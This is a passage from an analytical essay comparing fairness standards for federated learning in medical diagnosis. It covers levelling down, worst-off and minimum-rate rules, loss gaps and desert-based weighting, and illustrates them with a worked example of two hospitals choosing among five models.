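*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) defends equal error rates by arguing that nobody obviously deserves or needs more prediction errors than anyone else. This is a good argument against giving some people a worse model when a better one is available. It is much weaker when the errors come from blurred images, because adding errors for other people doesn't remove them. Mittelstadt and colleagues object that the argument ignores the harm to patients whose predictions get worse.

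A better defence of levelling down appeals to its indirect effects, and Mittelstadt and colleagues describe two kinds of case. In the first, resources are scarce. For example, a college that spends far more on men's sport than on women's may be unable to raise women's funding to the same level, so it has to cut the men's. In the second, levelling down is a form of protest. When opponents sued to stop Benton County, Oregon, from extending marriage to same-sex couples, the county suspended all marriage licences until the courts settled the matter, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a step towards equality.

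A developer could similarly withhold a model, or temporarily lower its accuracy for the largest group of customers, until it worked acceptably for everyone. Mittelstadt and colleagues think such justifications rarely apply to fairness methods, since researchers seldom connect the loss of accuracy to a plan like this. Accuracy also isn't scarce in the way money is, because a correct diagnosis at one hospital doesn't use up a correct diagnosis at another. However, a single shared model may have to favour one hospital when their data conflict.

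### Helping the worst-served, or setting a minimum

The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle allows inequality only if it benefits the worst-off. In federated learning, this usually means choosing the model with the highest worst-community accuracy. The main attraction is that other communities give up accuracy only if the worst-served community gains. But the gain may be tiny and the loss to everyone else large, especially if the worst-served community's labels are close to random.

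Papers use different names for these standards. *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) calls this rule "egalitarian" and contrasts it with the utilitarian rule of minimising the sum of all clients' losses. Carey and Wu (2025), in *Achieving Distributive Justice in Federated Learning via Uncertainty Quantification*, use "egalitarian" for similar accuracies across clients and treat Rawls's principle separately.

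Carey and Wu's experiments also show how a poor measure can hide levelling down. They treat the client with the noisiest data as the least advantaged. Their score for Rawls's principle is that client's change in accuracy relative to FedAvg, minus the average change for the other clients. On a dataset of traffic signs, their method scored highest, and they conclude that it benefited the least advantaged client most. But that client's accuracy fell from 93.6 to 87.5 per cent. The score was high because the other clients lost even more, about 14 points on average.

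Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer "minimum rate constraints", which require every group to reach a given level on a chosen measure, such as the share of cancers detected. Lowering a better-served group's rate never helps meet the requirement. In a test on the Adult data, they raised the share of women with a positive prediction to the men's level without changing the men's share. For the same degree of equality, this usually reduces overall accuracy more than the standard method does, because it changes predictions the model is more confident about.

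A minimum standard suits medical decisions well. If a diagnostic model needs to be right 80 per cent of the time to be safe, a hospital where it is right 70 per cent of the time shouldn't rely on it, whatever its accuracy elsewhere. But someone has to choose the minimum, and a hospital with old scanners may be unable to reach it with any model. Nakakita, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning with Relative Fairness*, object that guaranteeing a minimum overlooks differences between groups. If the minimum were 80 per cent, it would be acceptable for one community to get 80 per cent accuracy and another 99, even if the first could easily reach 95. They propose an index based on the ratio between large and small losses, but this again compares communities without taking into account what each could achieve.

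### Accuracy in proportion to what the data allow

In *FOCUS*, Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022) proposed equal loss gaps before Erraji and colleagues did. They argue that hospitals with detailed scans and carefully checked labels have little reason to join a network that lowers their accuracy to match that of hospitals with poor data. If those hospitals stay out, the others lose their help. Chu and colleagues measure unfairness as the largest loss gap minus the smallest.

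The paper's method, also called FOCUS, trains a separate model for each cluster of similar clients. Each client then combines the models' predictions, giving more weight to models that suit its data. In one test, seven clients had upright handwritten digits, two had digits turned by 90 degrees and one had upside-down digits. With FedAvg, the difference between the largest and smallest loss gaps was 0.363 and average accuracy was 92.9 per cent. FOCUS reduced the difference to 0.094 and raised accuracy to 95.3 per cent. AFL reduced the difference to 0.220 but lowered accuracy to 88.5 per cent.

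This is better evidence for separate models than for equal loss gaps as a standard of fairness. The client with upside-down digits needs a different model, but its data are no noisier than the upright digits, so the test doesn't reproduce the problem of good and bad scans.

Carey and Wu's "desert" standard goes further and makes accuracy a reward for contributing good data. *Models of fairness in federated learning* (2021) analysed fairness in proportion to the amount of data and suggested a version based on data quality as future work. Carey and Wu measure quality by how uncertain a locally trained model is about the client's examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

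| Data | Training | Client with noisiest data | Client with cleanest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirtyMNIST | Alone | 91.0 | 96.4 |
| | FedAvg | 87.3 | 96.0 |
| | Desert | 64.7 | 95.6 |
| Traffic signs | Alone | 89.4 | 98.1 |
| | FedAvg | 93.6 | 97.1 |
| | Desert | 46.3 | 98.3 |

On DirtyMNIST, desert training lowered the noisiest client's accuracy by about 23 points and did not raise the cleanest client's. On the traffic signs, it lowered the noisiest client's accuracy by 47 points and raised the cleanest client's by about one. Noisy data can't explain these losses, since the same clients reached about 90 per cent accuracy when they trained on their own.

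Part of the problem is that Carey and Wu measure desert by the correlation between noise and accuracy, with −1 as the ideal. On DirtyMNIST, FedAvg already scored −0.90, and desert training only improved this to −0.93. Correlation also doesn't measure how large the differences in accuracy are, so three clients with accuracies of 95, 94 and 93 per cent can score the same as three with 95, 65 and 35.

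Equal loss gaps and desert can therefore lead to very different models. Equal loss gaps allow a noisy client to have lower accuracy because some of its mistakes are unavoidable, whereas desert training may add avoidable mistakes to strengthen the link between accuracy and data quality.

### Two hospitals and five models

Suppose City hospital has new scanners and Valley hospital has old ones, and both see the same number of patients. With their present scanners, the best possible accuracy is 0.95 at City and 0.84 at Valley. They have to choose one of five models. The shortfall in the table is each hospital's best possible accuracy minus the model's accuracy there, so it corresponds to the loss gap.

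| Model | City | Valley | Average | AD | City's shortfall | Valley's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.830 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.815 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.800 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.780 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

Each model is the best choice by a different standard:

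- Model A has the highest average accuracy.
- Model B has the highest average among models that are right at least 75 per cent of the time at both hospitals.
- Model C has equal shortfalls.
- Model D is as good as any for the worst-served hospital and, unlike E, doesn't lower City's accuracy for nothing.
- Model E has equal accuracies.

For every 1,000 patients at each hospital, moving from A to B means 30 more correct diagnoses at Valley and 40 fewer at City. Moving from C to D means 20 more at Valley and 50 fewer at City. Prioritarian philosophers would give extra weight to benefits for the worse-off. If each correct diagnosis at Valley counts double, B is the best of the four options, and if it counts triple, D is best.

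City gets 40 fewer correct diagnoses with E than with D, and Valley gets the same number. E is therefore worse than D if correct diagnoses at City have any value, no matter how much more those at Valley count. Only someone who values equality for its own sake, or expects it to have some further benefit, has a reason to choose E.

### What counts as a community's best?

Valley's best possible accuracy is 0.84 because its scanners are old. If the health service bought new scanners for City and not for Valley, Valley's patients could fairly object to a standard that accepts 0.84 as their limit. With the same scanners, their best might be 0.95, the same as City's. Equal shortfalls would then require equal accuracies, so the standard that favoured model C would favour model E instead.

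The most serious objection to loss gaps is that they judge a model by the best it can do with a community's data. Poor data often result from poor service, so this standard treats an earlier disadvantage as a natural limit. Mittelstadt and colleagues give several examples, including health records that are less complete for Black patients and devices that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, which delayed their treatment for COVID-19. Some systems also use past spending as a measure of illness, so they underestimate the needs of people who had less access to care.

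The standard can also be misleading when the quality of the data changes. If Valley's images get worse, its best possible accuracy falls, so its shortfall may shrink even though its patients are no better off. New scanners could raise its best possible accuracy and make an existing model look less fair.

Carey and Wu recognise that the reason for poor data matters. In their examples, they suggest equal accuracy if a hospital has poor scans because it is underfunded, but accuracy based on desert if it had enough money and chose to spend less on scans. But their measure of data quality can't distinguish the two cases, because the images may be equally blurred in both. Even when the hospital is at fault, its patients probably had no say in what it spent, and they are the ones who get the wrong diagnoses.

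E is still not a good model, because lowering City's accuracy doesn't repair Valley's scanners. Dividing the accuracy gap into two parts is more useful. Under model A, AD is 0.22. Half of that is the difference between the hospitals' best possible accuracies (0.95 − 0.84 = 0.11), and the other half is the difference between their shortfalls from those accuracies (0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11). Better training can reduce the second part without lowering City's accuracy, but reducing the first takes better scanners or more informative records. Reporting only loss gaps would hide the first part, and reporting only AD would mix the two.

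This calculation requires an estimate of each hospital's best possible accuracy, which small hospitals can rarely provide. EAGLE uses the local model's result as the estimate, and Erraji and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if each client has enough data to train a good model alone. A true loss gap can't be negative, because no model can do better than the best one. The many negative gaps in their results therefore show that the local models often fell short of the best possible result. When they divided EMNIST almost evenly among the clients, FedAvg's loss was between 2.1 and 2.6 lower than the local models'.

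In practice, EAGLE therefore tends to equalise how much clients gain from federation, which can disadvantage small ones. Suppose City's local model has an accuracy of 0.92 and Valley's, trained on few records, has an accuracy of 0.70. Model A raises both by 0.02, so it is perfectly fair by this standard, even though it has the largest AD of the five models. In the Brazilian study, the smallest hospital gained far more from federation than the largest ones. If its loss improved in the same way, EAGLE would treat it as the best-served client and reduce its weight.

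Chu and colleagues estimate a client's lowest possible loss by training a model on the pooled data of all similar clients. This gives a small client a better estimate if it has similar partners. But the method requires knowing which clients are similar, which the researchers knew because they had rotated the images themselves. It also requires pooling data, which hospitals in a real network may be unable to do. And it doesn't help a client that is unlike all the others, such as the one with upside-down digits, whose estimate came from its own data alone.
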